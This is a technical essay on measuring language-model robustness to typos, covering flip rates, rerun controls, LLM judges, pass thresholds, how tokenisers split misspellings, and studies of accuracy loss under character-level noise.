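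McNemar's test works for this comparison too. The tester takes the first clean run as the reference and marks, for each input, whether the answer changed on the rerun and whether it changed after the edit. Suppose five inputs changed both times, three only on the rerun and 27 only after the edit. The test excludes the five, and the 27-to-3 split gives a *p* below 0.0001. Kübler and colleagues argue that no principled statistical test of flips alone is possible, because flips also occur when a model has not got worse. That is a good reason not to test whether the flip rate is zero, but comparing it with the flip rate on the rerun is more suitable.

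Subtracting the control's flip rate from the edited one shows roughly how much the edit adds. Zhang and colleagues make a similar correction using 20 runs of each unedited question. They call it a correction for noise rather than an unbiased estimate of the effect. It can remove most of an apparent effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-5.5's success rate on each question appeared to change by 4.2 points on average, but chance alone would have produced 2.8 of those points.

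The control has to match the test in everything but the edit. Faghih and colleagues left one model out of their rerun comparison because its original answers came from a different version of the software. Temperature also has to be the same. On a test of common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's answers to the same question differed in correctness 6.6 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.7, and a control run at zero would have missed much of that variation. Providers may change commercial models without notice, so it is sensible to alternate clean and edited prompts rather than run them on different days.

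### Comparing free-text answers

A classifier's labels either match or differ, but a chatbot can give the same answer in many wordings. The tester has to decide which differences count as a changed answer, and this decision can create false flips or hide real ones.

The strictest method is exact match, which counts any difference in the text as a flip. It suits single-word answers if the program first removes differences in capitals, spaces and punctuation. For longer answers, it mostly measures changes in wording. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero and found that distinct texts made up about 24 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's outputs. With altered prompts, the share was 57 per cent. These aren't flip rates, since every set of outputs contains at least one distinct text. But a tester who counted every new wording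 as a new answer would report a lot of brittleness that no user would notice.

Exact match can also hide flips if the tester compares each answer with an answer key and records only whether they match. Suppose the key has "Paris", and the model replies "Paris, France" to the clean question and "Lyon" to the edited one. Both are marked wrong, so the change from a right answer to a wrong one isn't recorded.

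Answer extraction takes only part of the reply, such as the last number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. It works well if the model keeps to the requested format. If a reply to an edited question ends "so she earns 18 dollars in 1 day", a program that takes the last number will extract 1 instead of 18 and report a false flip. If extraction fails on both replies and the program stores a blank for each, two different answers will look the same. Limits on reply length can cause similar errors. Faghih and colleagues warn that a limit of 256 tokens may have inflated the disagreement between repeated runs in some of their mathematics results. Testers should count failed extractions separately, because a typo that makes the model ignore the format is a different problem from one that makes it miscalculate.

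For open-ended answers, many testers use another language model, the judge, to decide whether two replies mean the same thing. LatticeFlow's *Text Robustness*, a commercial evaluation of chatbots, uses this method. The chatbot first answers the unedited question, then several versions with typos, changed capitals or new wording. The judge compares each new reply with the reply to the unedited question. It gives 1 if the two agree on the core facts and conditions, 0.5 if they partly match, and 0 if they contradict each other or the new reply fails to answer. The final score is the share of replies equivalent to the original, though the documentation doesn't explain how a 0.5 counts towards that share.

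The rule ignores harmless differences in wording but, like any invariance test, gives full marks when a model makes the same mistake twice. It also gives cautious responses a failing score. In one of LatticeFlow's examples, a user asks for the "boyling poit" of water, and the chatbot scores 0 for asking what the phrase means. That seems right for such an easy question, but if the unclear word were the name of a medicine, asking would be better than guessing.

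A judge model also makes mistakes, and its false alarms matter most when real flips are rare. Suppose a judge misses 10 per cent of real changes and wrongly reports a change in 3 per cent of pairs that mean the same. If the true flip rate is 5 per cent, the measured rate will be about 7.4 per cent. Running the same judge on the rerun control reveals much of this error, because the judge will produce false alarms there too.

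A judge can also give different verdicts on the same material. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the flip rate across repeated judgements at temperature zero was 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. The experiment used only 29 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but variation of that size could account for most of the flips in a typical test.

Even a judge that agrees closely with human raters can lead to false findings. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many of them. For numerical scores, the risk was greatest when agreement was almost perfect. Arawjo recommends having people score a small sample, using it to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the full results. In a test with 400 inputs, a simpler check is to read all 32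 pairs that the judge marked as flips, which takes less than an hour, and a random sample of the other 368 to see what it missed.

### Pass thresholds

Some testers set a pass mark, such as a flip rate under 10 per cent. LatticeFlow describes a score of 0.9 as "highly robust" and 0.7 as "moderately robust". These limits are conventions, since no calculation shows that 9 per cent is safe and 11 per cent isn't. The acceptable rate depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. More flips are probably acceptable in a film recommender than in a program that sorts emergency calls.

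A model can also pass by luck. The model in the example passes with a flip rate of 8 per cent, but its interval extends to 11.1 per cent. With 400 inputs, the whole Wilson interval is below 10 per cent only if there are 28 or fewer flips.

The choice of inputs can change the rate as much as the choice of model. Kübler and colleagues compared a compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B with the original on MMLU-Pro, and 20.6 per cent of the answers changed between right and wrong. When they removed the questions whose outcome had never varied in ten trial runs of the original, almost half the set, the compressed model's flip rate rose to 31.1 per cent. A tester using a fixed threshold could therefore pass or fail a model by changing the number of easy questions. Small differences in how studies program the same edits also make their robustness figures hard to compare, as *perturber* points out.

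Kübler and colleagues also tested a 5 per cent limit on flips, taken from earlier work on compressed models. Two compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B had flip rates of 8.7 and 9.0 per cent, so both would fail, but one was as accurate as the original, while the other had lost 0.8 points, a loss too consistent to be chance. A compressed version of the larger Llama-3.3 70B had a flip rate of 4.2 per cent and would pass, despite a clear loss of 0.6 points. These results come from compression rather than typos, but a limit on flips in a typing test has the same weakness if its purpose is to catch a loss of accuracy. It is more useful to compare the system with its previous version on the same stored inputs, and to report the rerun control alongside.

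A model that gives the same answer to every question never flips, so it passes any threshold on flips. The accuracy drop and the rerun control are also zero, so neither reveals the problem. For example, a chatbot that replied "Paris" to every question would get a perfect score under LatticeFlow's rule.

A model can look stable partly because it gets few answers right. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1's success rate per question on Humanity's Last Exam changed by only 1.0 points on average, but it answered just 3.8 per cent of the questions correctly, so few correct answers could become wrong. A threshold on flips therefore needs to be paired with a minimum accuracy on unaltered text, set high enough that a model giving the same answer every time would fail. If 240 of 400 reviews are favourable, for example, always answering "positive" gives an accuracy of 60 per cent, so the minimum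 has to be higher than that.

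## How one changed letter changes what the model reads

Most language models receive text as numbers, not letters. The tokeniser replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which is token 66917 as a whole word but 602, 8145 and 179086 when split into "un", "bel" and "ievable". The numbers don't show that both sequences spell the same word, so the model has to learn this from its training text. A small typo can therefore change the model's input a lot, and how much depends on the tokeniser.

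### One misspelling under three designs

The table shows what happens to "doctor" when a typist swaps its last two letters. The first row is an illustration, and the others are real tokeniser outputs listed in *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026).

| Design | Tokeniser | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | Illustration | doctor | unknown word |
| Subwords | GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
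| Subwords | Llama-3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| Subwords | Multilingual BERT | doctor | doc + tro |
| Bytes | ByT5 | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

Early systems, like most of the models that Naik and colleagues tested, had a fixed list of whole words. As Ayoobi and colleagues explain, any word missing from the training text became the same "unknown" token. This removed all information about the word itself, so the model could only infer the word's meaning from the rest of the sentence. The rest of the sequence stayed the same because one token replaced another.

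Most current models use subwords, usually built by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters or bytes, finds the two neighbours that occur together most often in a large body of text, and joins them into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full. A common word such as "doctor" ends up as one token, but the typo "doctro" is too rare for that and is split into smaller pieces. Different typos give different pieces, so an attacker has more options.

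Common misspellings may not be split into several tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokeniser built from web text with many examples of "teh" is more likely to have a single token for it. Random edits probably split words more often than the most common typing mistakes do, which is another reason a random-edit test can overstate the harm from ordinary typos.

The model has rarely seen some of the pieces. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how byte-pair encoding leaves by-products in the vocabulary. For example, "includ" is a frequent string while the method is running, but it hardly ever appears alone once "include" and "including" have their own tokens. The researchers classed between 4 and 10 per cent of the English tokens in six widely used tokenisers as such leftovers. A typo can bring them back into use. An extra "s" in "assembly" turns one token into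 "ass" and "sembly", and the model has had little training on "sembly".

A byte-based model avoids this by reading the bytes in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter is one byte, so replacing a letter changes one byte and swapping two neighbours changes two, while the rest of the word stays the same. However, the same text takes more tokens. In Altıntaş and colleagues' measurements, the tokeniser of ByT5, a byte-based model from Google researchers, needs an average of 4.40 tokens per English word, compared with 1.14 to 1.75 for the other 13 tokenisers.

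Levenshtein distance can count changes to tokens as well as to letters. Swapping the last two letters of "doctor" gives "doctro", which one subword tokeniser splits into "doct" and "ro". Turning the single token "doctor" into those two takes one replacement and one addition, a distance of 2. The distance is 3 with Llama-3.2's tokeniser, which also encodes "doctor" as one token, and 2 with ByT5's, which encodes it as six. Dividing each distance by the number of tokens in the correctly spelled word gives 2, 3 and 0.33, so relative to length, the swap changes the subword sequences six to nine times as much as ByT5's sequence.

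### How much of the token sequence changes

*When Is Noise Response Universal?*, published in August 2026, measures this for whole sentences. It covers 18 language models from nine families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. It also covers embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers for search or comparison. The researchers corrupted text in four main ways: replacing characters at random, simulating neighbouring-key typos, imitating scanning errors such as "m" for "rn", and dropping words. They varied the rate from zero to 50 per cent. They also tested eight of the language models on text with adjacent characters swapped.

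When each character had a 10 per cent chance of replacement, the distance between the clean and noisy token sequences was 0.66 of the clean length for Qwen2.5's tokeniser, 0.69 for Llama's and 0.71 for GPT-2's. Dropping 10 per cent of the words instead produced a distance of 0.11 for all three. By the unrounded distances, character noise changed the sequence 6.2 to 6.8 times as much as dropping words. For two tokenisers used in embedding models, the ratios were 7.8 and 9.8.

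These ratios overstate how destructive a single wrong letter is, because 10 per cent of letters is a much bigger dose than 10 per cent of words. A five-letter word escapes only if all five letters do, so the share of such words with at least one wrong letter is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

Character noise therefore affects about four times as many words as word dropping. It affects 27 per cent of three-letter words and 57 per cent of eight-letter words, so the factor depends on the text. If the factor is 4.1, dividing the gap of 6.2 to 6.8 by it leaves a gap of 1.5 to 1.7 for each affected word. This rough calculation is not from the study, but it suggests that the number of words affected could account for most of the gap. A character rate of about 2 per cent would make a fairer comparison, because it would affect a tenth of five-letter words.

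Another experiment in the study supports this. The researchers kept the share of wrong characters constant but grouped the errors into blocks, so that they fell in fewer words. The distance per token was 0.73 with isolated errors and 0.36 with blocks of 12 characters.

The study's figures for individual edits are more useful for a test with one edit per input. Editing one character changes 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, depending on the tokeniser, and dropping one word changes 1.0 to 1.7. A wrong letter therefore changes more tokens than a missing word does, but probably two or three times as many rather than six or more.

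More changed tokens don't necessarily mean more lost meaning. The same study found that, at an equal token distance, a word edit shifted a model's internal representation of the text about three times as much as a character edit. That makes sense, since "doctro" still contains most of the evidence for "doctor", while a dropped word leaves none. Zhu and colleagues' tests with mathematics problems provide more direct evidence on whether the extra tokens lead to wrong answers.

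### How far models differ

If tokenisers break up misspellings differently, models with different tokenisers should differ more under character noise than when words are missing. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* tests this by comparing each language model's next-token probabilities after the clean text with those after the noisy text. Each comparison gives an agreement score, which is 1 if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The paper measures the spread between models by dividing the standard deviation of the models' scores by their average at each noise level, then averaging the results over all levels.

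Across the 18 language models, this variation was 4.8 per cent under character noise (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 5.8) and 2.0 per cent when words were missing (1.4 to 2.3), and the two intervals don't overlap. In the test on eight models, it was 5.5 per cent for neighbouring-key errors and 4.9 per cent for swaps, so random letters aren't the only character errors that produce the wider spread.

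The spread between models could still be wider under character noise simply because that noise is stronger. The study's figures for embedding models help to rule this out. With 30 per cent of the words missing, nine such models kept between 63 and 65 per cent of their score on clean text in a sentence similarity test. With 10 per cent character noise, they kept between 51 and 63 per cent. The overall damage was roughly similar, but the gap between the best and worst models was 12 points instead of two.

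The case is weaker for language models. If the researchers divide each model's change by the highest level it reaches under heavy noise, the variation becomes 7.0 per cent for character noise and 5.7 per cent for missing words, a much smaller difference than before. In a separate analysis, differences between models explained only 4.6 per cent of the variation in responses to character noise. The rest came from sources such as the choice of sentence and the random placement of the errors, which is another reason to compare models on the same edited inputs.

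Language models that share a tokeniser can still react differently to character noise. According to Sun, Yang and colleagues, all Qwen models use the same tokeniser. Yet at 10 per cent character noise, the shift in next-token probabilities ranged from 0.266 to 0.363 across the seven Qwen2.5 models, where zero means no shift. That spread covers about four fifths of the range for all 18 models, which was 0.241 to 0.363. Qwen2.5 7B had a shift of 0.266 in its base version and 0.318 after training to follow instructions. The two versions have the same size and tokeniser, so the further training must have caused the difference.

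The tokeniser seems to matter more for embedding models. Their variation under character noise was 14.2 per cent overall, but 5.6 and 8.6 per cent within two groups that shared a tokeniser. However, models that share a tokeniser often share other features, so this comparison can't isolate the tokeniser's effect. The researchers also gave one character-based model and three subword models the same final training. At 10 per cent character noise, the character-based model kept 70 per cent of its clean score, while the subword models kept between 49 and 55 per cent. When words were missing, all four held up about equally well. This is better evidence of the tokeniser's effect, although the four models also differed in design and earlier training.

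### Changing only the tokeniser

To isolate the tokeniser's effect, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenisers. Each model had about a billion parameters, not counting those that represent its tokens, and trained on 100 billion tokens from the same collection of text in the same order. The tokenisers came from well-known models and had vocabularies of between 259 and about 256,000 tokens.

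The researchers then wrote 40 easy multiple-choice items, such as "The capital of France is", and native speakers translated them into Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Native speakers also wrote altered versions of each item by hand. One group of alterations, called noise, includes typos, neighbouring-key errors, missing letters, missing spaces and scanning errors. The score is the drop in accuracy as a fraction of accuracy on the unaltered items, so a model that falls from 90 to 81 per cent scores 0.10.

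Noise caused an average drop of 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other languages. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that fragmentation does more harm in languages that build long words from many parts. In Turkish, *gün sayısı* means "number of days". If the typist hits the space bar one letter late, the result is *güns ayısı*, which Llama-3.2's tokeniser cuts into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". None of these pieces is the word for "day". The gap with English varies by language. Neighbouring-key errors caused an average drop of 0.18 in both English and Italian, 0.24 in Turkish and 0.26 in Farsi. Removing the spaces from Chinese written in Roman letters caused a drop of 0.53, which raises the average for the other languages but has little to do with single letters.

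The model with ByT5's byte-level tokeniser had a drop of 0.18 in the other languages, tied with two others for the smallest. In English its drop was 0.14, barely better than average. It did well when letters were missing, with a drop of 0.09 against an average of 0.13, but slightly worse than average on typos, at 0.17 against 0.15. The English part of the benchmark has about 28 items per type of change on average, so one or two answers could account for these differences. Reading bytes seems to help against noise, but mainly outside English. The byte-level model was also trained on far less text than the others, 100 gigabytes compared with 216 to 477, because its tokens are so short. In a separate check, four models trained on equal amounts of text showed the same general pattern of robustness.

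Two of the subword models show how much the tokeniser can affect a score. The model with Comma's tokeniser got 95 per cent of the clean English questions right, and the one with multilingual BERT's got 93 per cent. Noise reduced those scores by 11 and 18 per cent of their original values, which by rough calculation leaves about 85 and 76 per cent. The models had the same design and learned from the same collection of text, but a tester who didn't know that might conclude that one understood English better than the other.

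The model with the TokenMonster tokeniser had the smallest drop in English, 0.10, but this is less impressive because it got only 88 per cent of the clean English questions right. The model with Aya's tokeniser had the largest drop, 0.19, but it got 97 per cent of the clean questions right, so both would be at about 79 per cent after the noise.

Sun, Yang and colleagues removed the rarely used leftovers from the tokeniser vocabulary of Qwen-3 8B, without retraining the model, so that the same misspelling split into more familiar pieces. On 10,000 questions with misspellings or other disturbances designed to trigger those leftovers, the model's score for overlap with the correct answers rose from 79.66 to 80.16 out of 100. The loss relative to clean questions fell from 1.78 to 0.82 points, but about half of that improvement reflects a lower score on the clean questions. The effect is small,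 even on questions chosen to show it, but only the change in how the tokeniser split the text can have caused it.

A changed letter can cause errors even when it doesn't split a word into fragments. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", six of the 14 models failed, although both words exist as single tokens. Model size also seems to matter for some kinds of change. The researchers trained models of three sizes with Llama-3.2's tokeniser and found that robustness to most changes stayed about the same as the models grew, but they name noise as an exception.

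### What this means for comparing models

A single-character test partly measures the tokeniser. Two models that understand clean text equally well can get different flip rates because one tokeniser keeps most of a misspelt word together while the other breaks it into rare pieces. This may not matter to a developer choosing between two chatbots, since users will get the wrong answers whatever the cause. It matters if the developer treats the score as evidence of how well a model understands language, or expects the ranking to hold for synonyms, longer sentences or another language.

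Comparing two versions of a model with the same tokeniser avoids most of this problem, because both receive the same tokens. Any difference in their scores must then come from the models or from chance. When the tokenisers differ, the tester can run each one on the stored pairs and record how many tokens each edit changes. If one model's extra flips occur mostly where its tokeniser splits a word into more pieces than the other tokeniser does, the extra splitting is a likely cause. If they occur just as often where both tokenisers split words similarly, the tester should look for the cause in the model itself.

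## What typing errors do to language models' answers

A disturbed token sequence sometimes leads to a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues measured how often, in a paper accepted at EMNLP 2026, a leading conference on language processing. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four benchmarks. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work. In HellaSwag, it chooses which of four endings best continues a text.

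The researchers used 1,000 examples from each benchmark and repeated the tests with three random seeds. They changed one letter in 5, 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the words, either replacing it with the character on a neighbouring key or swapping it with the letter next to it in the word. For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", which make a prompt longer but leave its original words intact. The table shows the four models' average accuracy at the 10 per cent rate.

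| Task | Clean | Keyboard slips | Swaps | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 85.9% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 85.8% |
| PIQA | 79.7% | 63.3% | 63.4% | 79.0% |
| HellaSwag | 61.6% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 61.8% |
| GSM8K | 68.6% | 55.7% | 44.4% | 68.2% |

Both kinds of typo, keyboard slips and swaps, lowered every model's accuracy on every task, while fillers never lowered it by more than two points. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen3.5-9B answered 84.5 per cent of the clean questions correctly, 84.0 per cent with fillers, 70.6 per cent with keyboard slips and 56.9 per cent with swaps. Average accuracy across all models and tasks fell from 74 per cent on clean prompts to below 40 per cent when 30 per cent of the words had typos.

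Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning suffers most. That is true of swaps, which lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points, but keyboard slips lowered accuracy more on PIQA (16 points) than on GSM8K (13 points). Guessing gets half the PIQA questions right, so the fall from 79.7 to 63.3 per cent removed more than half of the models' advantage over guessing. At the 30 per cent rate, keyboard slips brought PIQA accuracy down to about 49 per cent, where it could hardly fall further. On GSM8K the model has to produce a number, so accuracy can keep falling towards zero, which makes the decline look steeper.

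### Typos in numbers

Some of the loss on GSM8K comes from edits that changed the problem, because Zhu and colleagues' program could edit numbers. They examined 237 cases in which a model had solved the clean problem and then received a version with swaps. The answer became wrong in 77 per cent of cases where a swap changed a number, compared with 33 per cent where the numbers stayed intact. Of the three predictors of failure they tested, only whether a swap had changed a number was significant.

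Their explanation is that a quantity appears only once in a problem and nothing else in the text reveals it. But a changed number can also change the right answer, so even a perfect reader would lose accuracy on this test. This may also be why swaps did so much more damage than keyboard slips on GSM8K but not on the other tasks, though the analysis of numbers covers only swaps. Misspelled words do harm too, since a third of the answers went wrong even when every number was intact.

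The harm depends on which words contain the typos. Another experiment used mathematics problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Swaps in the part needed for the solution lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while swaps in an irrelevant passage of the same length lowered it by 2.5 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Why the answers change

Zhu and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to the unusual tokens created by fragmentation, which they say draw too much of the model's attention. Attention determines how much the model uses each token when processing the others. In one example, typing errors expanded a problem from 48 tokens to 63, and the fragments received 67 per cent of the attention in the layers examined. The model had correctly answered 14 before the errors were added, but afterwards it answered 4, a number it had copied from the problem.

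To rule out prompt length as the cause, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B five versions of 500 GSM8K problems.

| Version | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 69.4% |
| Fillers | 63 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 66.2% |
| Keyboard slips | 62 | 64.2% |
| Swaps | 62 | 68.2% |

The filler tests show that a few extra tokens do little harm. The evidence that fragmentation does harm is weaker, because keyboard slips lowered the score by only two points more than filler of the same length, or ten questions in 500. Swaps fragmented the text just as much as keyboard slips did, yet the model scored higher with swaps than with filler. The researchers acknowledge that the result for swaps doesn't fit the fragmentation explanation and rely on a regression instead.

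The regression covers 4,160 cases in which a model initially answered correctly. Each increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation was associated with 1.93 times the odds of a wrong answer, or 2.84 times after the researchers adjusted for the change in prompt length. But the data combine all four typo rates, and a prompt with more typos has both more fragments and more damaged words, so the regression can't separate the effect of splitting words from that of misspelling more of them. In the smaller analysis of 237 cases, all with a 10 per cent typo rate, the share of damaged tokens did not predict failure.

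The most informative experiment repaired the model's internal processing while leaving the typos in the prompt. The researchers ran each model on clean and misspelled versions of 100 GSM8K problems. They then copied the attention pattern, the token content (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model), or both from the clean run into the misspelled one. The table shows how much of the accuracy lost to swaps each repair recovered. A negative figure means that accuracy fell further.

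| Restored | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Token content only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Restoring both attention and content gave back about 24 of the 34 points Llama had lost. Qwen had lost only 14 points, so a few questions can change its percentages greatly. For the other three models, restoring both clearly helped. Restoring attention alone made two of those three significantly worse, presumably because the model then attended to the right place but retrieved the wrong content. Restoring content alone clearly helped only Llama.

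These results suggest that typos harm answers by changing both the tokens and the model's attention to them, and that correcting only one is unreliable. But the results don't isolate the effect of fragmentation, because restoring the clean content also restores any number that a swap had changed. Part of the recovery may therefore come from restoring the original problem.

A further test also casts doubt on fragmentation as the main cause. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B text with errors typical of scanned documents. At the higher of two rates, these errors created about three times as many new tokens on GSM8K as the swaps did, but lowered accuracy by two points, compared with 16 for the swaps. The number of extra tokens is therefore a poor guide to the number of wrong answers. The researchers say scanning errors did less harm because they produce pieces the model has seen before. Swapped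 digits could also explain some of the gap.

Damaged tokens are also useful to the model. When the researchers reduced the model's attention to them, accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 31 points, which suggests that the model uses the fragments to reconstruct the intended word. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), a study of programming and mathematics tasks, similarly identifies internal clean-up of the text as a key reason models tolerate character noise. The study did not trace this process to particular parts of a model.

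Correcting the prompt beforehand doesn't reliably help. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B, a spell-checker recovered 30 per cent of the accuracy lost to keyboard slips on BoolQ and 13 per cent on GSM8K, but made the results with swaps worse. Having the model rewrite the prompt first cut accuracy on BoolQ from 73 to 13 per cent, because the rewriting changed the passage the question was about.

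### Different drops at the same typo rate

Zhu and colleagues' paper contains several measurements of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with typos in 10 per cent of the words, and they disagree widely.

| Experiment | Questions | Clean | Keyboard slips | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 1,000 | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Prompt-length control | 500 | 69.4% | 64.2% | 68.2% |
| Replacing damaged tokens | 100 | 80% | 42% | not tested |
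| Correcting the prompt | 100 | 81% | 65% | 67% |

Keyboard slips lowered scores by 18 points in the main results, 5 in the control and 38 in the token-replacement experiment. Swaps lowered them by 28 points in the main results and about 1 in the control. Chance can't explain the gap between the main results and the control, because a score from 500 questions is uncertain by about four points either way. The control's questions don't seem to have been easier, since the two clean scores are almost identical.

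The difference probably comes from how the experiments made the typos or worded the prompts. The paper says that its repair experiments used different questions and prompt templates, and that one set of tests on other benchmarks used separate code to make the typos. It doesn't explain the much smaller drop in the control. Typos lowered accuracy in every row, but the 18-point figure is not a reliable estimate of how much a 10 per cent typo rate lowers this model's accuracy.

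### GPT-5.4 and other commercial models

Larger commercial models get more of the clean questions right, but typos still lower their scores. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning off and with it set to high, as well as the older GPT-4o. The table shows average accuracy over the four benchmarks, again with typos in 10 per cent of the words.

| Model | Clean | Keyboard slips | Swaps |
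|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no extended reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, extended reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |

These averages rest on only 100 examples per task, so a score near 70 per cent is uncertain by about nine points either way. Zhu and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes typos more harmful, because the model carries an early misreading through more steps, but the evidence for this is thin. Most of the difference under keyboard slips comes from HellaSwag, where GPT-5.4 lost 23 points with extended reasoning and 6 without it. On PIQA, it lost less with extended reasoning (8 points) than without it (16 points). A new sample could change these comparisons considerably. Still, it seems safe to say that extended reasoning did not protect the model.

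GPT-5.4's losses on GSM8K also need careful interpretation, because some of the answers marked wrong after swaps may have been correct solutions to problems with altered numbers. Swaps lowered its accuracy from 97 to 82 per cent without extended reasoning, and from 96 to 73 per cent with it. Keyboard slips lowered it by only 4 and 9 points, respectively.

Other studies also found losses in commercial models. *Brittlebench* reports that word-level edits, which include typos and spacing changes, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6.5 points. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* found that wrong letters in Korean text still did more harm than missing spaces in tests of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. GPT-5.4 is the newest frontier model tested in these studies, so they don't show how its successors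 perform.

### One chosen typo

An earlier study, *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), shows what a single edit can do when a program chooses it. The study allowed four kinds of typo: a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter and an extra space. The program used gradients to find the most influential words in a question, then tried a batch of random typos in those words. It kept the typo that most increased the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." To make more edits, it repeated the process on the altered question.

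The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, the model with the highest clean score of the four that they attacked directly on GSM8K.

| Chosen edits per question | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7% |
| 1 | 38.6% |
| 2 | 35.4% |
| 4 | 27.1% |
| 8 | 19.2% |

One edit therefore lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, so at least 5.1 per cent of all answers changed, or nearly 12 per cent of those that were correct at first. The effect varied between models. Llama2-7B lost 5.5 points on the same benchmark, and Gemma-7B lost 1.2.

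The researchers could not run the search on GPT-4 because outsiders can't access its gradients, so they tested it on questions with typos chosen to mislead Mistral-7B. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 88 to 87 per cent with one edit and to 81 per cent with eight. This small effect doesn't show how much typos chosen specifically for GPT-4 would have lowered its accuracy.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Mistral-7B failed more than half the unaltered problems, whereas GPT-5.4 solves nearly all of them. Extra spaces were the most common edit in the published set of altered questions, so the attack also differs from a test that changes only letters. The study is still useful because few others report results for exactly one edit per question.

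### Differences between tasks, languages and model sizes

The effect of typos depends heavily on the task. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* covers 12 languages and puts typos in 10, 40 or 70 per cent of the words. At the lowest rate, the Qwen models' scores hardly changed on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On mathematics problems, their average score fell from about 40 per cent on clean text to about 27 per cent at the highest typo rate, even though the typo generator leaves numbers alone, including number words such as "three" and "hundred".

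Larger models tended to lose a smaller share of the score they got on text without typos. The table shows the average loss across tasks and languages for models trained to follow instructions, at a typo rate of 10 per cent.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

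Larger models were clearly more robust to typos in the Gemma and OLMo families but not in Qwen, where the smallest and largest models lost the same share of their scores. Training a model to follow instructions raised its scores on text without typos but didn't make it more robust.

Typos usually did more harm in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. At a 10 per cent typo rate, the Gemma models lost 11.9 per cent of their score in Russian and 10.6 per cent in Bengali, but only 1.5 per cent in German. Their English score rose slightly. The researchers conclude that English is consistently the most robust language, but Qwen lost 5.6 per cent in English and less in French, German, Russian and Arabic. The benchmarks don't all cover the same languages, so some of these differences may reflect the mix of tasks.

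The method used to generate typos can affect a model's score as much as the language of the question. One study compared three methods using a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and questions in English, German, French and Hindi. With typos in 10 per cent of the words, the model solved 53.8 per cent of the mathematics problems when the typos followed the keyboard layout, 53.3 per cent when they came from Wikipedia's edit history, and 46.9 per cent when they were random letters. With typos in 40 per cent of the words, the figures were 42.7, 36.2 and 26.0 per cent. Random letters therefore considerably exaggerated the harm in mathematics, but on natural language inference they gave nearly the same results as keyboard-based typos at both rates.

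Multiple-choice tests of knowledge seem much less sensitive to typing errors. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested 12 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU, which covers academic subjects from history to physics. The questions were edited, but the answer options were not. With keyboard-type errors in 10 per cent of the words, the models lost between 0.8 and 2.8 points, or 1.6 on average. With errors in half of the words, they lost 6.1 points on average. Doubled letters in 10 per cent of the words lowered scores by 0.8 points on average.

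Kodavali and Singh found no clear link between model size and robustness. Phi-4, the largest model, lost 2.4 points on MMLU at the lowest typo rate, and only the much smaller Phi-3.5-mini lost more. The researchers suggest that both models were less robust because their training relied on artificial text and included little messy writing, but they did not test this.

Some of Kodavali and Singh's other results are harder to trust. On MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with up to ten answer options, one Gemma model with 2 billion parameters scored 7.4 per cent on the clean questions and 22.2 per cent with typos. Another went from 9.4 to 28.9 per cent. Both clean scores are below the 10 per cent or so that guessing would give, so a fault in scoring the clean answers is a more likely explanation than typos tripling a model's accuracy. Kodavali and Singh nevertheless call these models resilient.

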